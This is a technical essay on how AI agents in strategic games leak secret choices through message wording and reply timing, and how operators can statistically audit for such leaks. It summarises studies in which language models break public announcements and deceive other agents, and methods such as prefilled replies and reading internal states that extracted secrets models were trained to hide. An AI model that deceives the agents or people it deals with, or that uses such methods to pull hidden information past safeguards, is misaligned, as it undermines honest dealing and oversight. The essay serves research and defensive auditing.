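An ally may share knowledge with the agent without sharing a secret code. In *SNEAK*, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested whether language models can use such knowledge to send a hint that helps an ally more than an outsider. They based the task on the party game The Chameleon. A model sees a category, a list of 10 to 12 words from it, and one secret word from the list. It must write a message of one to five words that shows it knows the secret word without making the word obvious.

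The test has 1,394 items from 117 categories, and language models play both readers. The ally knows the secret word and sees six messages, of which five are decoys written without knowledge of the secret. It must pick the real one. The outsider, called the chameleon, sees the word list and the message, and must guess the secret. Avsian and Heck read off the probability that each reader gives to the right answer and rescale it so that guessing at random scores 0 and certainty scores 1:

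utility = max(0, (p_ally − 1/|M|) / (1 − 1/|M|))

leakage = max(0, (p_outsider − 1/|W|) / (1 − 1/|W|))

SoftScore = utility × (1 − leakage)

|M| is the number of messages and |W| is the number of words. If the ally gives the real message a probability of 0.9 among six possible messages, utility is 0.88. If the outsider gives the secret a probability of 0.5 among twelve possible words, leakage is 0.45, and the SoftScore is 0.48. Under the stricter BinaryScore, a message succeeds only if the ally's top choice is right and the outsider's is wrong. All scores are percentages averaged over three reader models (Mixtral-8x7B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B).

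| Writer of the message | Utility | Leakage | SoftScore | BinaryScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 7.9 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| Synonym of the category | 31.5 | 7.6 | 28.4 | 30.1 |
| Synonym of the secret | 75.7 | 71.0 | 12.3 | 12.2 |
| Human participants | 91.3 | 33.8 | 59.2 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.5 | 49.9 | 21.0 | 20.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.4 | 69.2 | 22.2 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.3 | 11.9 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
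| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.5 | 75.4 | 23.8 | 23.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 95.2 | 67.1 | 29.5 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 90.8 | 67.8 | 25.6 | 24.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.2 | 59.2 | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 96.5 | 71.0 | 26.6 | 26.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.7 | 56.7 | 18.3 | 17.8 |

Most models wrote hints that were almost as clear to the outsider as to the ally. Claude's leakage of 69.2, with twelve words on the list, means the outsider gave its secret word a probability of roughly 72%, compared with about 39% for the human participants' words. One message for "dog" was "Fetch", which gave the word away almost completely. "Salty" for "ocean" was better, since it also fits "sea". Seven of the nine models had a lower SoftScore than a program that sends a synonym of the category.

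Having the model write a hint and then a second hint based on the first reduced leakage for some models. For Gemma 3, leakage fell from 59.2 to 26.4, but utility also fell, from 92.2 to 63.3. For GPT-5.4, leakage rose from 49.9 to 68.2. Letting the models reason first also had mixed results, lowering leakage to 47.9 for Gemma 3 but raising it to 67.8 for GPT-5.4.

The gap between people and models is probably smaller than the table suggests, because the two groups had different instructions. The models' prompt asked for a message that should "strongly hint at the secret word" and set it apart from the other candidates. The people's instructions asked them to make guessing hard for anyone who didn't know the secret. Avsian and Heck also collected three human answers for each of 117 items and counted only the best one, while they scored each model on a single answer per item.

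The readers are another source of error. When people took the outsider's role, individual guesses were right 44.6% of the time, and the most common guess among five people was right 68.4%. The reader models' guesses matched that most common guess on two-thirds of the items.

SNEAK tests a narrower task than telling an ally the random choice. The ally already knows the secret, so the message only has to prove that the sender knows it too. The sender also makes no move and cannot stay silent. In the benchmark, one or two words often let an outsider pick out the secret from a dozen candidates, and this result carries over to games. Leakage generally fell as the list of candidates grew, and a choice between Left and Right has only two candidates, the fewest possible.

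### Private plans and public announcements

In Cicero, the model that writes the messages is given the plan. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same arrangement with language models in six games. Groups of five agents played ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, then the agents announced their intended actions one after another, and each chose its real action after seeing all the announcements. Each agent's private plan was included in its prompt for the announcement. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, and the 126 combinations of game and group produced about 126,000 decisions.

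Three of the games have only two actions. In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. Each does better by ordering the expensive dish, but everyone gets $3 if all order the cheap dish and $2 if all order the expensive one. In El Farol Bar, each agent goes to a bar or stays home. Each visitor gains $10 if fewer than half of the agents go and loses $5 otherwise. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, one agent has to give up a $1 gain, or every agent loses $5.

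Shi and colleagues sort every decision by whether the announcement matched the plan and whether the action matched the announcement. With two possible actions, their figures also show how often the announcement, or the private plan, matched the action the agent then took. The table gives these rates for groups in which all five agents ran the same model.

| Game | Model | Announcement named the action | Private plan named the action |
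|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | GPT-5.2 | 3.3% | 99.9% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.3% | 99.5% |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 1.6% | 99.4% |
| El Farol Bar | GPT-5.2 | 50.7% | 61.5% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.4% | 68.4% |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4% | 100% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | GPT-5.2 | 70.8% | 53.7% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.1% | 64.4% |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 34.3% | 90.5% |

Llama in El Farol Bar comes close to the agent that always lies, since reversing its announcement correctly predicts its action 98.6% of the time. But a counterparty wouldn't need the announcement, because the payoffs imply that Llama stayed home in 999 of 1,000 decisions. GPT-5.2 earned exactly $2 in every round of the Diner's Dilemma, which happens only if all five agents order the expensive dish. These agents were predictable because they hardly varied their play, so there was little or no random choice for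 their messages to reveal.

In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2's public announcement matched its action more often than its private plan did. The agents wrote their announcements after their plans, and all but the first announcer had already seen what some of the others intended. An outsider who read only the chat might therefore have predicted GPT-5.2's action better than an intruder who read only its plan. Match rates alone don't show how much the chat added, because that depends on how often each announcement went with each action. Shi and colleagues did not test how well an observer could predict an action from the messages.

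When an agent broke its announcement, its private plan had usually named a different action. Where lying was most common, this was true in more than 90% of cases. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, however, it was true of only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken announcements. The models wrote these plans when asked for them, and the plans may not reflect the computation that decided the action.

A rule for decoding one model's lies can also stop working within a few rounds. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke its announcement every time in the first round and 6% of the time in the second. It still almost always ordered the expensive dish, but began to announce this truthfully. In a public-goods game, GPT-5.2's rate of broken announcements fell from 97% in the first round to 1% in the ninth.

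In the Diner's Dilemma, one Llama agent earned less than the four Claude agents it played with because it believed their announcements. It tended to order the cheap dish when they announced that they would, but they ordered the expensive one. Llama earned an average of $0.02 a round, compared with $2.62 for each Claude agent.

A companion paper on single-round games, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), groups lies by who benefits and counts how often a model tells each kind when it has the chance. This is closer to what a counterparty needs, because it links lying to payoffs both sides can see.

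Announcements were compulsory in those games. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues let GPT-5.4 agents choose whether to speak, and converse freely, while gathering resources in a simulation. No prompt mentioned deception or strategy. Over 6,000 agent-rounds, 28.65% of messages were deceptive when the agents' goals were aligned, 21.65% when they were competitive and 19.31% when they were mixed. Competitive agents hoarded resources and withdrew from the conversation. Their rounds with planned deception outnumbered those with impulsive deception by 4.01 to 1, while among aligned agents impulsive rounds were 4.23 times as common as planned ones.

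In 61% to 93% of the planned rounds, the agents deceived by withholding information and sent no deceptive message. Checking messages for lies would miss these plans, but a counterparty could still learn from the silence. If an agent stays quiet in 80% of the rounds in which it plans to hoard and 20% of the others, silence has a likelihood ratio of 4. That ratio can't be calculated from the study's percentages, because it also depends on how often agents stay quiet when they plan nothing. An agent can avoid this leak by sending messages on a fixed schedule.

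### Recovering a word that a model hides

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, studied the problem from the guesser's side. They trained versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game, giving hints about one secret word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") without saying the word. The word did not appear in the training conversations. A smaller model then read one exchange and got one guess.

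In response to ordinary questions about the game, the model gave hints that were sometimes enough to identify the word. It usually refused demands to reveal the word, and these refusals contained no information because a model hiding "moon" refuses in the same way as one hiding "gold". This matches the last row of the table of habits, where the agent always refuses.

Another of their models had learned the user's gender and denied knowing it, but its answers to everyday questions about health or lifestyle still fit that gender. If an agent refuses to discuss its move, a counterparty can likewise ask a harmless question whose best answer depends on the draw, such as what the agent would like to talk about next.

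Cywiński and colleagues also tried to get past the refusals:

- They wrote the beginning of the model's reply themselves, for example "My secret is:", and let the model finish it.
- They had the model write the user's next message, since the training had taught secrecy only to the assistant's side of the conversation.
- They read the model's internal states for words it was representing and not writing.

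Having the model finish a prepared reply or write the user's message revealed the secret more than 90% of the time for both the gender model and a third model that followed a hidden encoded instruction. Both methods did much worse on the guessing-game model, whose training had strongly suppressed the English word, though asking for the word in another language helped. Reading the internal states gave weaker but fairly consistent improvements for the gender and instruction models.

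Training had built the word and the gender into the models, but the encoded instruction was in the third model's prompt, much as a draw in an agent's notes is in its input. Even that success rate doesn't transfer directly, because Cywiński and colleagues had trained the model never to reveal the instruction, and an ordinary agent has no such training. The guesser also had only one exchange, and a longer conversation could reveal more. A counterparty that only chats with the agent usually can't write the start of the agent's replies or inspect its internal states. It could write the start of a reply if the operator offered the agent through an interface that accepts partly written replies, so the operator should turn that feature off while the agent holds a draw.

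## Testing an agent for leaks

An operator can close the leaks they have thought of by sending messages at fixed times and using a talker that can't see the draw. To look for other leaks, the operator can collect everything the counterparty would see and try to guess the draw from it.

1. List what the counterparty can observe between the draw and its own binding move. A chat partner sees the text of each message, its length, the time it arrives, and any refusal or silence. Add token counts, log-probabilities or packet sizes if the counterparty could get them, even through someone else.
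2. Run many episodes with the same model, instructions, tools and server as in live play. Record the observations and, in a separate file, the move the agent drew.
3. Train a predictor on some of the episodes to guess the draw from the observations alone.
4. Score it on held-out episodes, meaning ones it has never seen.
5. Convert its accuracy into lost payoff. In matching pennies, an accuracy of q costs the agent 2q − 1 a round.

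Steps 3 and 4 follow a general method for deciding whether two sets of samples come from the same source. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) analyze this method in detail in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*. If observations after Left and after Right have the same distribution, no predictor can do better than a coin toss, so the number of correct guesses follows the binomial distribution with probability ½. With 800 held-out episodes, luck alone produces 440 or more correct guesses about one time in 400, so an operator who counts 440 should conclude that the agent leaks.

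The predictor can be as simple as a cut-off on the reply time. For text, it can be a small neural network, or a language model that reads the chat and guesses the choice, as in the leakage score of Avsian and Heck. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a network with a single layer of 20 units, and making it more flexible did not noticeably help. It distinguished machine-learning papers on different subjects in every trial, with test sets of 138 to 394 papers. Messages written after Left and after Right differ far less than papers on two subjects do, so detecting a leak in them takes many more episodes.

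### Draws that are not 50/50

A predictor can score well without any leak if the agent plays one move more often than the others. When the agent plays Bottom two-thirds of the time, a predictor that always guesses Bottom is right 67% of the time. In *Information Leakage Detection through Approximate Bayes-optimal Prediction*, Gupta, Wever and Hüllermeier (2024) therefore measure a leak as the predictor's gain over the best constant guess.

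A real leak can also leave accuracy unchanged. Suppose that in the earlier game, where Row plays Top a third of the time, Column sees a signal that is right 60% of the time. Even after a "Top" signal, Bottom is still more likely (57%), so Column's best guess is always "Bottom" and the signal doesn't improve accuracy. Column still gains by replying to the signal, which cuts Row's payoff from 0.667 to 0.533.

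*On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) averages the error rates of the two classes, so that the more common draw doesn't dominate. Gupta and colleagues score the predictor's probabilities instead of its guesses, with a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true draw. The gain over a constant prediction is the number of bits the observations reveal. It is hard to tell from the number of bits how much the agent loses in play. A signal that predicts a fair coin correctly 60% of the time reveals only 0.03 of a bit, but the agent loses 0.2 a round in matching pennies.

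The most direct measure of a leak is how much it raises the counterparty's payoff. In each held-out episode, the operator uses the predictor's probabilities to choose the counterparty's best reply. The leak's value is the average payoff of these replies minus the average payoff of the best single reply used in every episode.

### How many episodes

NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, derives the number of trials needed to tell a proportion p₁ from a fixed value p₀ using the normal approximation. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size), the formula is

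n = [1.96·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

With p₀ = 0.5, this gives:

| Accuracy to detect | Agent's loss per round | Held-out episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.40 | 47 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 194 |
| 55% | 0.10 | 783 |
| 52% | 0.04 | 4,904 |
| 51% | 0.02 | 19,620 |

To detect a loss half as large, the test needs about four times as many episodes. The predictor also needs episodes for training, which leaves fewer for testing. With 2,000 episodes in total, a simple rule that trains on 400 and reaches 54% accuracy has an 89% chance of detecting the leak on the other 1,600. A flexible predictor that trains on 1,500 and reaches 56% accuracy has only a 77% chance on the remaining 500, but it gives a better estimate of what a skilled counterparty could win. Cross-validation eases this conflict by splitting the data into, say, ten parts and testing on each in turn while training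 on the other nine.

A null result rules out only leaks large enough for the test to detect. If a predictor is right in 398 of 780 episodes (51%), the 95% interval runs from 47.5% to 54.5%, so the agent could still be losing 0.09 a round. That limit applies only to this predictor, and a better one might detect a larger leak. In simulations, *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) found that a test based on accuracy had slightly less than the best attainable power.

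Gupta and colleagues tested their detectors on a web server that they could make leak. In half of the cases, the server took slightly longer to process badly formatted messages. With about 1,700 to 4,100 recorded messages per case, the best detectors classified 99% of cases correctly when the delay was longer than 25 microseconds. For shorter delays they classified about 68% correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. An operator can check its own test the same way, by planting a leak, such as an extra 0.1 seconds after Left, and seeing whether the predictor finds it.

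Sometimes a leak test should be reported as inconclusive. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, scored language models on every decision in five small games of hidden information, and withheld a score, with a stated reason, whenever the run could not support it. The reasons included too few usable records and a model that did the same thing whatever it saw. At temperature 0, the model never varied its action in 10 of the 38 match-ups where a near-equilibrium player did. An audit of such an agent would find no leak because the agent makes no random choice.

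### Forcing the draw

In the basic test, the conversation varies along with the draw, which can hide a leak. To remove this variation, the operator can copy a recorded conversation at the moment of the draw, make the agent draw Left in one copy and Right in the other, and continue both with the same scripted messages from the counterparty. The same kind of copying exposed forgetful Hangman hosts, but here the operator compares the text, length and delay of the agent's messages. Any consistent difference between the copies comes from the draw.

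The earlier agent's replies average 2.6 seconds after Left and 2.0 after Right, with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. If some conversations raise harder questions, so that average reply times vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, a predictor that ignores the conversation is right only 57.5% of the time. A counterparty that knows how long such questions usually take is right 73% of the time. The basic test would then understate the loss, at 0.15 a round instead of 0.45. It would also need about 220 conversations to detect the gap reliably, while the forced test would need about a dozen pairs.

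Engineers test chips for leaks in a similar way. *The uncertainty of Side-Channel Analysis* (2020) describes a neural network that learns to tell apart two sets of power recordings from a chip, one made with partly fixed data and the other with random data. The network trains on 1,000 or 3,000 recordings, and a binomial test on 10,000 others shows whether the sets differ.

If the operator writes "Left" into the agent's notes by hand, the test misses any leak in the drawing step, such as a second request for a random number. It is better to choose the random number the agent receives, let it do everything else as usual, and record its move, because models don't always turn the same number into the same move. The operator should also vary which copy runs first, since the second may get a faster reply just because the service has cached the shared beginning of the conversation.

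With an open-weight model, the operator can compute the probability of each reply under both draws, so it needs fewer runs to measure the leak through wording. To measure the leak through delay, it still has to collect response times.

### Several clues at once

The counterparty can combine evidence from every channel, so the test should too. In the earlier examples, the reply "Ready." has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.80 = 1.125 in favor of Left, and a delay of 2.6 seconds has a ratio of 2.05. If the reply and the delay are independent given the draw, their ratios multiply to 2.31, which makes Left 70% likely.

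If they are correlated, the second ratio has to take the first clue into account:

ratio for both = ratio for the delay × P("Ready." | delay, Left) / P("Ready." | delay, Right)

Suppose that among replies that take 2.6 seconds, "Ready." is equally common after Left and Right. The wording gives no information beyond the delay, and Left is 67% likely. If "Ready." instead makes up 95% of such replies after Left and 70% after Right, the delay and wording together favor Left by a ratio of 2.79, making Left 74% likely.

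Two clues that are useless separately can together reveal the draw completely. Suppose that after drawing Left, an agent says "Ready." when it is slow and "All set." when it is quick, and that after drawing Right it does the opposite. If it is slow half the time after either draw, a predictor that sees only the wording or only the timing will guess the draw correctly 50% of the time, but one that sees both will always be right. An operator that tests each channel separately would pass this agent, so the test needs a single predictor that sees all the observations at once.

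### How an audit goes wrong

An operator that tunes the predictor on the test episodes will find leaks that don't exist. If it tries 20 predictors that do no better than chance on the same 200 episodes and keeps the best, that one will typically score 56% or 57%, which looks like a loss of about 0.13 a round. Gupta and colleagues tune only on the training data. They also test ten predictors and correct for the number of tests, because ten independent tests at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm 40% of the time if there were no leak. Their correction compares the smallest of the ten p-values with a tenth of the chosen level, the next with a ninth, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. They report a leak only if at least five of the ten pass.

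The final check of a repair also needs new test episodes, because an operator that changes the agent until the old ones show no leak has fitted the agent to those episodes.

If a draw persists over several turns, the test should cover the whole conversation. A clue that lets a counterparty guess the draw correctly 52% of the time from one message would take almost 5,000 episodes to detect. If the clues are independent and normally distributed, a counterparty that combines 20 messages about the same draw guesses correctly 59% of the time, and one that combines 100 messages does so 69% of the time. The operator also has to keep all the messages from one conversation together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the predictor can recognize a conversation from its subject and recall the draw it learned in training, which would look like a leak. For the same reason, 20 messages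 about one draw count as one episode in the sample size.

Testing one version of a model and deploying another makes the result unreliable, because small changes in setup can greatly change behavior. When Foster had Nemotron 3.5 Lightning answer without reasoning, the model chose an action 48 percentage points more often when the prompt called it Z than when the prompt called it W. With Gemma 4, multiplying every prize by ten raised the share of one action from 21% to 40%, and multiplying by ten again lowered it to 25%. These are changes in which move a model picks, and Foster leaves open whether such habits carry over from one deployment to another. Leaks may or may not be steadier. The safe assumption is that an audit covers only the model version, prompt, tools and reasoning settings that the operator tested.

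### A predictable policy or a leaked draw?

If a predictor guesses the agent's move 60% of the time, the cause may be a leak or a habit of playing that move. Better random numbers can fix a habit, but they won't stop reply times from revealing the draw. That takes better secrecy, which won't help if the agent's habit is already public.

To separate a leak from a predictable policy, the operator trains a second predictor that sees only public information from before the draw, such as the rules, the conversation up to that point, and the agent's past moves. Its accuracy measures how predictable the policy is. Any additional accuracy from the full predictor comes from the leak.

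The early predictor should see every public detail that might matter, including the order in which the prompt lists the actions. In Foster's study, when Nemotron reasoned before playing Column without a random number tool, it chose the first-listed action in 95.5% of its replies, although its totals for the two actions looked close to even. Foster collected 1,440 replies per condition from each open-weight model, which gave an 88% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point departure from 50/50 after allowing for six tests.

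A habit and a leak can hide each other. If an agent picks one option 60% of the time and also gives off a signal that matches its choice 60% of the time, an opponent who uses both guesses correctly no more often than one who uses either alone. The full predictor then does no better than the early one, so comparing them doesn't reveal the leak. Forcing the draws exposes the leak, because each option then comes up equally often.

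| Predictor using only information from before the draw | Predictor using everything | Predictor using everything, with forced draws | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | Nothing that this test could detect |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | Leaked draw |
| 60% | 60% | 50% | Predictable policy |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | Both |

### A worked audit (illustration)

This example and its numbers are invented. Each morning, a retailer's agent decides which of a supplier's two warehouses, North or South, to inspect. It has to choose early because the inspector needs time to travel. During the morning the agent answers four messages from the supplier about paperwork, and at noon the supplier decides where to store a faulty batch. The retailer gains $1,000 if the inspector goes to the warehouse holding the batch and loses $1,000 otherwise, so the agent's best strategy is to choose at random with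 equal odds. There are 250 inspections a year. The language model picks the warehouse itself and may use a random number tool. The supplier can see the text and timing of the replies, and it learns afterwards which warehouse was inspected.

The operator simulates 3,000 mornings, trains its predictors on 2,000 and tests them on the other 1,000. The agent chose North on 600 of the test mornings. The early predictor, which is given the date and the past inspections, predicts North every time. For the forced test, the operator runs 400 new conversations twice each, once with each draw, using predictors trained on other forced runs.

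| Test | Runs | Right guesses | Accuracy | Loss per round, in units of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information from before the draw | 1,000 | 600 | 60.0% | 0.20 |
| Everything the supplier sees | 1,000 | 606 | 60.6% | 0.21 |
| Forced draws, everything | 800 | 484 | 60.5% | 0.21 |
| Forced draws, wording only | 800 | 420 | 52.5% | 0.05 |
| Forced draws, reply times only | 800 | 476 | 59.5% | 0.19 |

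Six extra right guesses in 1,000 could easily be luck, so the first two rows by themselves suggest a predictable policy and no leak. The forced draws show a leak as well. Without one, the expected score would be 400 right guesses out of 800, and 484 is almost six standard deviations above that. The leak is mostly in the reply times. The wording result could be luck, since a score at least that far from 400 turns up about one time in six with no leak. The operator reads the logs and finds that the agent looks up train times only when it has drawn South.

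If the operator deploys the agent as it is, a supplier that notices both faults will gain about $53,000 a year at the retailer's expense. Correcting the 60/40 mix to 50/50 would only reduce the annual loss to about $52,500 if the reply times still leaked the choice, and hiding the reply times without correcting the mix would reduce it to about $50,000. So the operator makes both repairs. A small program now draws the warehouse with fresh randomness from the operating system, and the software sends every reply at a set time, late enough for even the slowest branch to finish.

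Before testing again, the operator decides that it can accept a loss of 0.05 a round, or $12,500 a year. That loss corresponds to a predictor accuracy of 52.5%, which takes about 3,140 runs to detect. The operator runs 1,600 new conversations twice each. The new predictor is right in 1,616 of the 3,200 runs, or 50.5%. The upper end of the 95% interval is 52.2%, which corresponds to a loss of 0.045 a round. The operator deploys the agent and plans to repeat the forced test whenever the model, the instructions or the tools change.

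If 1,700 guesses (53.1%) had been right, the estimated loss would have been 0.06, and the operator would have had to look for the remaining leak. Changing the mix would help in this game only if one draw leaked more than the other. For example, if a clue followed half of the South draws and none of the North draws, the supplier would guess right 75% of the time against a 50/50 mix, but only 67% of the time if the agent played South two-thirds of the time. If a missed batch cost more at one warehouse than at the other, the operator could also have worked out a leak-adjusted mix and compared its savings with the cost of closing the leak.
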